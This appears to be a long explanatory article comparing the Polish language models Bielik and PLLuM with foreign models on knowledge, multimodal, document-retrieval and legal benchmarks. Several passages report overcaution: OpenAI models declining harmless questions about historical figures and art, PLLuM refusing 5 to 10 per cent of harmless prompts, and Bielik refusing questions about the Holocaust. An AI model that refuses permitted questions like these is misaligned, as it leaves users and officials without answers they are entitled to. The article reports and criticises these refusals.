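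PLLuM's PLCC scores depend heavily on the version. Ociepa and colleagues list Mixtral 8x7B, the starting model for PLLuM 8x7B, at 35.33. The PLLuM 8x7B chat version with an open licence has 54.17, and the non-commercial one, which was trained on more Polish data, has 68.17. A smaller non-commercial PLLuM from July 2025, with 12 billion parameters, scored slightly higher, at 69.67. Oxido may have tested either 8x7B version, and their scores differ by 14 points.

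### Bielik and OpenAI's open models

Kondracki correctly says that Bielik beats OpenAI's open-weight models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on PLCC. Ociepa and colleagues report a score of 32.3 for the smaller model. Codesota's *GPT-OSS-120b* lists 54.3 for the larger one, which is 17 points behind Bielik 3.0 despite being more than ten times its size.

Category scores are available for the previous version, Bielik 2.6, which averaged 65.5. Codesota's *Bielik-2.6* gives the same average as the paper by Bielik's makers, which is some evidence that the figures were copied correctly. The table's grammar score for Bielik is calculated from that average and the other five category scores.

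| PLCC category | Bielik 2.6 | OpenAI's 120B model |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 62 | 38 |
| Culture and tradition | 68 | 46 |
| Art and entertainment | 61 | 42 |
| History | 72 | 65 |
| Geography | 75 | 71 |
| Grammar | 55 | 64 |

Bielik's lead comes mostly from vocabulary, customs and the arts. The American model is ahead in grammar, as Llama was a year earlier. PLCC's grammar questions cover theory as well as usage, so a model might fail to name a part of speech and still write correct sentences. But the grammar scores are consistent with Bielik's weak result when Oxido asked it to correct a text full of errors. Training on more Polish text seems to have given Bielik a lot of knowledge about Poland without making it especially good at explaining the rules of Polish or correcting mistakes.

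Kondracki's comparison is useful to a bank choosing a model for its own server, but it does not apply to ChatGPT, which runs on a different and much stronger model. GPT-5.2 scored 89.33 on PLCC with its highest reasoning setting.

### Multiple-choice tests

Bielik 3.0 scored 65.93 on the Open PL LLM Leaderboard, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (65.49) and about four points below the leader, Mistral Large (69.84). According to Ociepa and colleagues, the leaderboard's tasks include judging whether a review is positive, sorting headlines by topic, spotting hate speech, recognising paraphrases, and answering questions about a passage.

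In most of the tasks, the model chooses from a list of options. Often a program reads the probability the model assigns to each option, such as A, B, C or D, and takes the highest as its answer, so the model writes nothing. In other tasks the model generates text. The leaderboard's code on Hugging Face has some tasks in both forms, including the one on reviews. For the published figures, the model first sees five solved examples, which few chatbot users would think to provide.

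Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Polish Language Modeling Through Tokenizer Optimization* that the scores are also adjusted for guessing. Blind guessing among four options gets 25 per cent, so under the usual formula a raw result of 70 per cent becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60 per cent.

Such a test shows whether a model understands a Polish text well enough to classify it, but a model that can do that may still write terrible Polish. Dadas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model from 2024, how to avoid colds and flu. Its reply invented the word *wakcynacja* from the English "vaccination", recommended inoculation against *grzebień* ("comb"), and ended in English. The same model scores 54.93 on the Open PL LLM Leaderboard, almost the same as a preview of EuroLLM 22B (55.17), but only 17.67 on PLCC.

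The exam questions that Jassem and colleagues collected have the same limitation. They come from Poland's Central Examination Board and cover 154 subjects, from school mathematics to forestry. The team left out questions that depend on a picture and again compared the probabilities of the four answers. Mistral Large came first with 67.17 per cent. Bielik 2.1 got 57.52 per cent, the best result for a model with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

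Bielik looks better on the Polish-language exam that pupils take at the end of the eighth grade than anywhere in the Oxido ranking. Version 2.1 answered 72 per cent of the closed questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Mistral Large and nine more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pupils averaged 62 per cent, though their exam also had open questions. In eighth-grade mathematics, the pupils scored 50 per cent and Bielik 38.

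So Bielik can be very good at recognising a correct answer about Polish, but neither of these tests measures the separate skill of writing a correct and pleasing one.

### PUMA: pictures, sound and documents

PUMA, published by the PLCC team in August 2026, has 900 tasks in nine equal categories, three each for images, sound and documents. Wilkowski describes published examples in which models must identify traditional soups from photographs, order Polish computer games by release date from screenshots, or judge statements about barbecuing after listening to a monologue in Silesian dialect.

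The marking is strict, and a transcript of a recording earns its point only if more than 90 per cent of the words are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 79.7 per cent, ranging from 91 on questions about speech to 56 on music and other sounds. The best entry from another company, a pair of OpenAI models that shared the work, scored 63.9. That pair also refused to answer 36 of the 600 knowledge and comprehension questions. Many of OpenAI's refusals concerned historical figures and works of art, which Dadas and colleagues consider perfectly safe subjects. Like Bielik, OpenAI's models evidently lost marks by declining harmless questions.

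The Polish entries, LLaVA-Bielik and LLaVA-PLLuM, could take part only in the six image and document categories. Both were early attempts to enable Polish models to process images. The image and document averages in the table are calculated from the category scores.

| Model | Images | Documents | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 47.3 | 63.7 | 55.5 |
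| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.0 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 16.0 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 12.3 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

These results are very poor, but they are weak evidence about the models Oxido tested. LLaVA-Bielik uses version 2.6 of Bielik, and LLaVA-PLLuM uses a 12-billion-parameter model. Both failed mainly at reading documents, a skill that depends on training with images of text. On the image questions, which require knowledge of Poland, LLaVA-PLLuM did slightly better than a Mistral model twice its size. A good text model combined with a poor image reader would produce much the same pattern.

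### Who made the tests

Several of these tests come from people with a stake in the results. SpeakLeash, which makes Bielik, hosts the Open PL LLM Leaderboard. The Polish versions of Chatbot Arena and two other English benchmarks also grew out of the Bielik project. PLCC and PUMA come from the National Information Processing Institute, a member of the PLLuM consortium, and Dadas co-wrote a 2024 paper on PLLuM. Jassem and colleagues work at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, which was not one of the consortium's six founding members. Their questions come from the state exam board.

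There is little sign that test makers favour their own models. The first PLCC paper included no PLLuM scores and singled out Bielik for praise. PUMA ranked LLaVA-PLLuM near the bottom. A French model is first on the leaderboard run by Bielik's makers.

A subtler problem is that developers can use a test's scores to guide a model's development. Ociepa and colleagues tracked Bielik 3.0's score on the Open PL LLM Leaderboard throughout its main training. At the end of each stage, they took the saved versions with the best benchmark scores, merged them in various combinations and kept the best combination. This is ordinary practice, but it can raise scores on the chosen tests by more than the model has improved. The effect can't have been large here, since Bielik's leaderboard score rose only from 65.71 in version 2.3 to 65.93 in version 3.0. Its PLCC score rose by almost ten points between the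 same versions.

### PLCC and the Oxido ranking side by side

Few of the exact models in the Oxido test have a published PLCC average, so the table uses closely related models for the others. The figures for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Grok come from Codesota, and the rest come from Ociepa and colleagues.

| Oxido place | Model in the Oxido test | Model with a PLCC score | PLCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 97.0 |
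| 2–3 | Qwen 3.5 Plus | Qwen-Max (older) | 50.8 |
| 2–3 | Llama 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | 58.2 |
| 4–7 | GPT-5.2 | Same, highest reasoning setting | 89.3 |
| 4–7 | Grok 4.2 | Grok 4 | 90.5 |
| 4–7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 71.0 |
| 9 | Mistral 3 | Mistral Large 2407 (older) | 54.2 |
| 10 | Bielik 3.0 | Same | 71.8 |
| 11 | PLLuM 8x7B-2025 | PLLuM 8x7B, open or non-commercial | 54.2 or 68.2 |
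| 12 | EuroLLM 22B | EuroLLM 9B (smaller) | 41.0 |

Gemini ranks first in both tests, and Bielik ranks above PLLuM, which ranks above EuroLLM. The tests differ most in how they rank Qwen and Llama. On PLCC, Bielik answered 82 more questions correctly than Llama 4 Maverick. Jeleśniański noticed the discrepancy when he checked the PLCC leaderboard on 9 March 2026. He suggests that some models are strong at everything, while others are best at everyday writing and weaker at short answers to highly specific questions.

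Other tests give this explanation some support. The Complex Polish Text Understanding Benchmark (CPTUB) covers irony, idioms, implied meaning and trick questions. In May 2026 a mid-sized Qwen 3.5 led the list on Codesota with 4.34. Ociepa and colleagues report 3.93 for Llama 4 Maverick, 3.73 for Bielik 3.0 and 3.01 for PLLuM 8x7B, the same order as in the Oxido test. Llama led Bielik mainly because of the trick questions, while Bielik scored higher on idioms, 3.96 to 3.48.

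Two international tests show a similar split between understanding Polish and knowing about Poland. On the Polish part of Belebele, where the answer to each question is in a passage the model is given, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat Bielik 3.0 by 87.6 to 82.1. On the Polish part of INCLUDE, which draws on local school and professional exams, Bielik won by 69.0 to 58.9. Both pairs of figures come from Ociepa and colleagues, who developed Bielik and so had no reason to favor Qwen.

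Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Bielik 3.0 are level on PLCC, yet Oxido's panel clearly preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Bielik. The newer version and web access may have helped Sonnet, but much of its advantage probably came from how it wrote and advised.

Search may matter for Qwen and Llama too, since models taking PLCC receive only the question. Earlier Qwen models have modest PLCC scores, so Qwen's first place on current facts about Poland in the Oxido test is surprising unless it looked the facts up or the new version has far more knowledge than the old ones.

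PUMA suggests that Qwen3.5 answers questions about Poland better than older Qwen models. On the image questions about Polish history, daily life and geography, the largest Qwen3.5 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Oxido also tested. The older models' PLCC scores are therefore a poor guide to Qwen 3.5 Plus, and its high place in the Oxido ranking looks less surprising.

The same cannot be said for Llama. Its PLCC score is for Llama 4, the generation Oxido tested, and on PUMA's image questions Maverick got less than half of Qwen's score. Meta's chatbot may have made up for this with search and a pleasant style. Longer answers may also have helped, since human raters tend to prefer them, while PLCC's exclude rules can penalise them. Or Llama may have been lucky, since the test used only one answer per task and Llama's came last in the raters' file. Llama's place in the Oxido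 ranking is the one that most needs a second test.

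## How Polish models perform in the work they were built for

The makers of Bielik and PLLuM want people to judge their models by document work on an institution's own servers. In several teams' tests of that kind of work, both families do much better than the Oxido ranking suggests. On questions about Polish administration, the largest PLLuM came close to the leading commercial models of early 2025. But some foreign open-weight models of similar size are about as good, and a buyer could install those on the same server.

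### Answering from documents

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Kocoń and colleagues built one as a prototype assistant for citizens. It works like this:

1. The team collected 1,943 documents from three government websites and cut them into 8,880 passages of up to 5,000 characters. Their program cut at headings and put the opening of the document in front of every passage, so a passage about fees still shows which permit the fees are for.
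2. When someone asks a question, two searches look for matching passages. One looks for the same words. The other compares meanings, using a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts.
3. Another small model, called a reranker, compares the question with the passages found and puts the most relevant first.
4. The program places up to five passages in the prompt, together with the question. In the team's tests, the prompt also told the model to use only these passages, cite them by number and admit it if they did not contain the answer.
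5. The language model writes the answer.

Bielik or PLLuM does only the last step, which is to answer from the passages the search finds. In a trial with 1,000 questions, the search put a correct passage among its first five results 94.9 per cent of the time. For about one question in twenty, even a perfect model would have had no correct passage to answer from. The Polish institute OPI PIB reports that its search model PolDense 1B has the highest average score in a public ranking for Polish.

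Small models benefit most from this arrangement because they no longer need to remember the facts, only to understand a few pages and write a correct answer. Blachnik and Chmielewski's *Comparison of Large Language Models Supporting the Polish Language* mentions another advantage for companies, which is that the search can skip files a particular employee isn't allowed to open.

### Bielik against PLLuM

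Smits and Walkowiak (2026), in *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia*, tested five models and two compressed versions of the largest on 1,000 quiz questions. For each question, every model received the same ten Wikipedia passages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared the answers two at a time, with correctness as the most important criterion. It judged each pair five times, in random order, and the majority decided. The 21 pairs of models required 105,000 judgements in total.

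They turned the results into ratings (π) with the Bradley-Terry model, which works on the following rule:

probability that model *i* beats model *j* = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

PLLuM 12B got a rating of 1.273 and Bielik 2.6 got 1.061, where the average is 1. At those ratings, PLLuM would win about 55 of 100 comparisons between them.

| Model | Rating | Energy per question (kilojoules) | Average answer (tokens) |
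|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 70B | 1.292 | 21.6 | 255 |
| PLLuM 12B | 1.273 | 3.5 | 235 |
| PLLuM 70B, compressed to 8 bits | 1.207 | 63.1 | 223 |
| Bielik 2.6, 11B | 1.061 | 10.2 | 670 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.800 | 4.2 | 386 |
| PLLuM 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.734 | 43.1 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 0.632 | 4.3 | 173 |

PLLuM 12B was practically as good as the 70-billion-parameter version and used a sixth of the energy, about one watt-hour per question. Bielik used nearly three times as much energy as PLLuM 12B, almost entirely because its answers were nearly three times as long. Instructing Bielik to be brief might remove most of that difference.

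The compressed versions store each parameter in fewer bits. The eight-bit version of PLLuM 70B needed about half the memory, 70 gigabytes instead of 131, with little loss of quality, but the four-bit version gave much worse answers. Both versions used more energy, which Smits and Walkowiak attribute to software that handles these formats poorly. Kondracki told XYZ that Bielik now runs on a laptop with a graphics processor and loses only a little quality. Because the loss can vary so much with the degree of compression, a buyer should test the exact version on offer.

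PLLuM may have had a small advantage. Walkowiak also co-wrote the main PLLuM paper, and the prompt is almost word for word the one the PLLuM team wrote for its own tests. If the team trained its models on similar prompts, the models would have been better prepared for this one.

In the other comparison, Bielik 2.3 gave consistently more accurate and relevant answers than PLLuM 12B. Bartanowicz and Jassem (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Leading Polish Language Models in a Real-world RAG Scenario*, used the technical documentation of a low-code platform, which is software for building applications with little programming. They first compared search methods using NDCG, a measure that is higher when the right passages appear near the top of the results. They then gave the best method's results to both models. Several evaluators scored the answers and also chose between them in pairs.

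In one study, an older Bielik beat the same PLLuM model that beat a newer Bielik in the other. The documents, the search and the judges differed between the studies, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. An institution choosing between the two models would learn more from testing both on fifty questions about its own files than from either study. A company may be unable to use the PLLuM 12B tested in both studies, because its licence is non-commercial.

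### Foreign models of similar size

Neither study shows whether a foreign model of the same size would do the job as well, which is what a buyer is most likely to ask. Bartanowicz and Jassem compared only Polish models, and the one foreign model Smits and Walkowiak included has about a third as many parameters as Bielik.

Kocoń and colleagues made a more useful comparison. They wrote 100 questions about public administration and supplied five passages with each. A program checked whether the answers contained the required facts, avoided wrong ones and cited the right documents. It also checked whether the model declined questions it couldn't answer from the passages and stayed polite when a user asked for insults. In one question, a woman has spent 4,000 zlotys on her grandfather's funeral and her sister has spent 1,000, and the model has to work out each sister's share of the state funeral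 allowance (3,200 and 800 zlotys).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 8B | 8 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 12 | 83.5 |
| Bielik 2.2 | 11 | 82.7 |
| Bielik 2.3 | 11 | 79.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 65.7 |

The consortium made PLLuM 8B by further training a Llama model, which raised its score by about 20 points. This is strong evidence that training on Polish and on the task itself helps small models. Among larger models, PLLuM 70B scored 89.7, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and just behind GPT-4.1 at 90.2. But Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 89.2 with well under half as many parameters as PLLuM 70B. The test had only 100 questions, so a half-point difference is not meaningful.

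PLLuM's makers trained their models on material from the same government websites that supplied the test passages. They also ran a second test, with 110 different questions and another language model to mark the answers. This showed that some of their internal versions were fitted too closely to the first test. On the new questions, the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B came first with 90.3, followed by PLLuM 70B with 87.6. Bielik 2.2, which is one-sixth the size of Llama, scored 85.5. Kocoń and colleagues say Llama won because it copied a lot of text from the passages, which raised its marks for completeness.

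In 2025 Blachnik and Chmielewski asked models to find ten figures in long Polish statistical reports, varying the length of the text and the position of the figure. NeuralDaredevil, a foreign 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3, made about half as many errors as PLLuM 12B or Bielik 2.3. But all of Bielik's errors came from a single question, and replacing that question could have changed the ranking. The text gave a rise from 17.1 to 21.9 per cent, and Bielik kept returning the first number instead of the second.

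A public office also has to think about misuse. Kocoń and colleagues tested models with thousands of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. PLLuM models gave unsafe replies less than 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 32 per cent for Llama and Mistral models. But PLLuM models also refused 5 to 10 per cent of harmless prompts, while the foreign models refused fewer than 1 per cent. Officials may well stop using an assistant that needlessly refuses their questions that often.

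None of these document tests includes Qwen, one of the two open models that did best in the Oxido test. *Making Bielik LLM Reason (Better)* (Trybus, Bartnicki and Kinas, 2026), by a team that includes Bielik's own developers, provides some evidence on reasoning. It tested models on logic, puzzles and the analysis of arguments in Polish. Qwen3 8B scored 68 per cent, while Bielik 3.0 scored 45 and Gemma 3 12B scored 44. An internal version of Bielik trained specifically for reasoning scored 56. Logic puzzles differ from finding a rule in a regulation, but a small Qwen is worth shortlisting for a buyer whose questions require several steps of deduction.

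### Legal work and the claim about GPT-5

The makers' boldest claims are about law. Kondracki told XYZ that a version of Bielik tuned by the company Gaius-Lex does better than GPT-5 on Polish legal tasks, but he gave no score and named no test.

Gaius-Lex sells a legal research and drafting service. CodeX TechIndex's *Gaius-Lex* lists it as a Kraków business founded in 2024. The company also ranks models. According to Gaius-Lex's *Polish Legal RAG Leaderboard*, the models answer questions using legal passages, resolve contradictions between rules and decide whether a hypothetical case meets the legal conditions. GPT-4o scores the answers to the basic questions from 0 to 2.

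The notes to the leaderboard do not establish Kondracki's claim. They mention GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and add that it sometimes returned an empty answer. The Gaius-Lex model they describe was built on Llama 3, not Bielik. Kondracki could still be right, since a small model trained for one narrow task can beat a large general one. But confirming his claim would require a published comparison with the full GPT-5, preferably by someone who doesn't sell the tuned model.

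An independent legal exam gave less favourable results. The Public Procurement Office wanted to know whether AI could help the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested Bielik 2.6, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet on the entrance exam for the Chamber's members. The team built a search system over statutes, rulings and commentary. All three models did well enough on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none passed the written part, which asks for a judgment in a realistic case. The models invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly.

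Bielik also needed more help. When told to answer with a single letter, it nearly always added a justification. When the team required a fixed format, it made so many errors that they dropped the requirement and had GPT-4o reformat its output. That workaround would not suit an office that chose Bielik to keep its files in-house, because it sends the results to OpenAI.

Karp and colleagues also found that language models acting as examiners often disagreed with the official committee. This is a reason for caution about every ranking that uses a model as judge, including those by Gaius-Lex and by Smits and Walkowiak.

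### Who uses the models

The best-documented use of PLLuM is a government trial, described by Kocoń and colleagues, that tested it as an assistant inside mObywatel, the state's app. They report that the first user tests were promising but do not give the number of users or the share of wrong answers. Regional offices in Olsztyn, Kielce, Poznań, Kraków and Warsaw supplied sample questions from foreigners and chose people to test an assistant that would answer them.

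Bielik has a longer list of reported users, but the evidence for its use is weaker. Kondracki says Proste Pismo ("Plain Writing"), the application that simplifies official letters, dates from Poland's presidency of the EU Council in 2025. He names two of the banks that use it, Pekao and Credit Agricole. An outside expert quoted in XYZ also says Polish banks use Bielik, because the data never leave their servers. But XYZ printed no confirmation from the banks or the Ministry of Finance, and nobody quoted there says how many letters the application handles or how often staff must correct them.

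Kondracki also points to downloads, which reached a million a month in August 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita. That shows a lot of interest among developers, but not how many organisations rely on the model, because one developer may download it dozens of times while a bank needs only one copy.

### Why choose a Polish model?

In *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* (Rotkiewicz, 2026), Marek Magryś, director of the Cyfronet computing centre, compares Bielik and PLLuM to forklifts and the American models to container ships. Either can move a packet of paper, but they are designed for different loads. He adds that neither Poland nor Europe has the money to build models as large as the American and Chinese ones. Smaller models can handle particular tasks, and a company can run them in its own server room without losing control of its data.

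Control over data is a good reason to choose a local model, but the model does not have to be Polish. Llama and Qwen scored far higher than Bielik in the Oxido test, and a bank can keep its files just as private with either one installed locally.

Hardware limits that choice, though. Maverick, the larger of the Llama 4 models that Meta released, has about 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 800 gigabytes, compared with 22 for Bielik. An office with a single graphics card can't run it, so it would have to choose among Bielik, a small PLLuM and the smaller versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which Oxido did not test. The Polish models are competitive with others of that size.

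A second argument is independence from foreign suppliers. Nobody can switch off a model that is already on a company's server, wherever it came from, but Meta or Alibaba might stop publishing new versions or tighten the licence. That would affect Polish developers too, since they built Bielik from a Mistral model and the largest PLLuM from Llama. To train the assistant for citizens, the consortium also had foreign models write questions and answers, which people then checked.

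The argument from skills is more convincing. The expert in XYZ recalls asking Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI about the future of projects such as Bielik. Zaremba replied that building models creates expertise at home. People who have trained a model can adapt and run any other, including a foreign one whose maker has abandoned it. This justifies paying for Polish research teams even if their current model isn't the best, but it gives an individual bank much less reason to buy that model.

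Kondracki told XYZ that for a job such as summarising ten documents, a company is better off using tools from OpenAI or Anthropic than buying a server and setting up Bielik. The case for Bielik is strongest when the documents are confidential, the task recurs often and the budget covers only modest hardware.

### Bielik 3.1 and the plans for larger models

SpeakLeash and Cyfronet released Bielik 3.1 in November 2026. It still has 11 billion parameters, but they trained it on another 500 billion tokens and raised the number of languages from 32 to 56, according to eGospodarka.pl. Its score rose by 8 percentage points on the reading test Belebele and by 5 on the exam-based INCLUDE. Both tests cover many languages, so these gains don't show how much the model's Polish improved.

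The new version can also call outside tools, return answers in a fixed format and reason step by step when the user turns that mode on. Its makers tested these abilities with benchmarks including τ²-bench, in which the model plays a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and has to complete a task in several stages. The reported gains on such tests reach 45 percentage points, but a model that rose from 5 to 50 per cent would still fail half the tasks. Warsaw Business Journal calls the model experimental and writes that the team has only begun preparing its agent capabilities.

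Tool use could help with one weakness seen in March, Bielik's missing facts. An add-on released with version 3.1 lets Bielik make simple decisions, and Kondracki says such a system could recognise a question that needs current data and start a web search. With search, Bielik could look up the opening of *Pan Tadeusz* or the founding date of a company. Visitors to the public chat page will benefit only if its operators connect a search engine.

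Fixed-format output addresses the problem Karp and colleagues had, but that problem matters more to offices than to chat users. The reasoning mode addresses the poor results that Trybus and colleagues found, but it may add little in a repeat of the Oxido test, where Bielik already did well on the deduction tasks. None of the announced changes addresses the refusals to answer questions about the Holocaust, the weak text correction or the flat humour. Polish also has to share the same 11 billion parameters with the 24 added languages.

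PLLuM's makers devoted their 2026 work to an assistant for officials, which the ministry and NASK presented in August. The assistant works with legal sources, a task close to what the document tests measure. This work doesn't make PLLuM better at giving advice or writing sales emails, the tasks where it fell furthest behind in March. According to Magryś, the largest PLLuM model still has about 70 billion parameters.

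Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile released successors to the models Oxido tested. A better Bielik could therefore finish tenth again.

SpeakLeash's main goal now is a model with more than 100 billion parameters and its own architecture, which would end the team's reliance on Mistral. Kondracki says this would also let the team enter competitions that require an original design. A second model, for analysing documents that include images, is at an advanced stage. Kondracki complains that money and graphics processors are scarce, and that public funding can take 11 months to arrive.

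A larger Bielik would probably do better in a test like Oxido's, because it should know more and write better. The benefit for document work is less certain. Smits and Walkowiak found almost no difference between PLLuM's 12- and 70-billion-parameter models once both had the right passages, and they needed two data-centre processors to run the larger one. At two bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter Bielik would need at least 200 gigabytes, far too much for the consumer graphics card that the present model was designed to fit.
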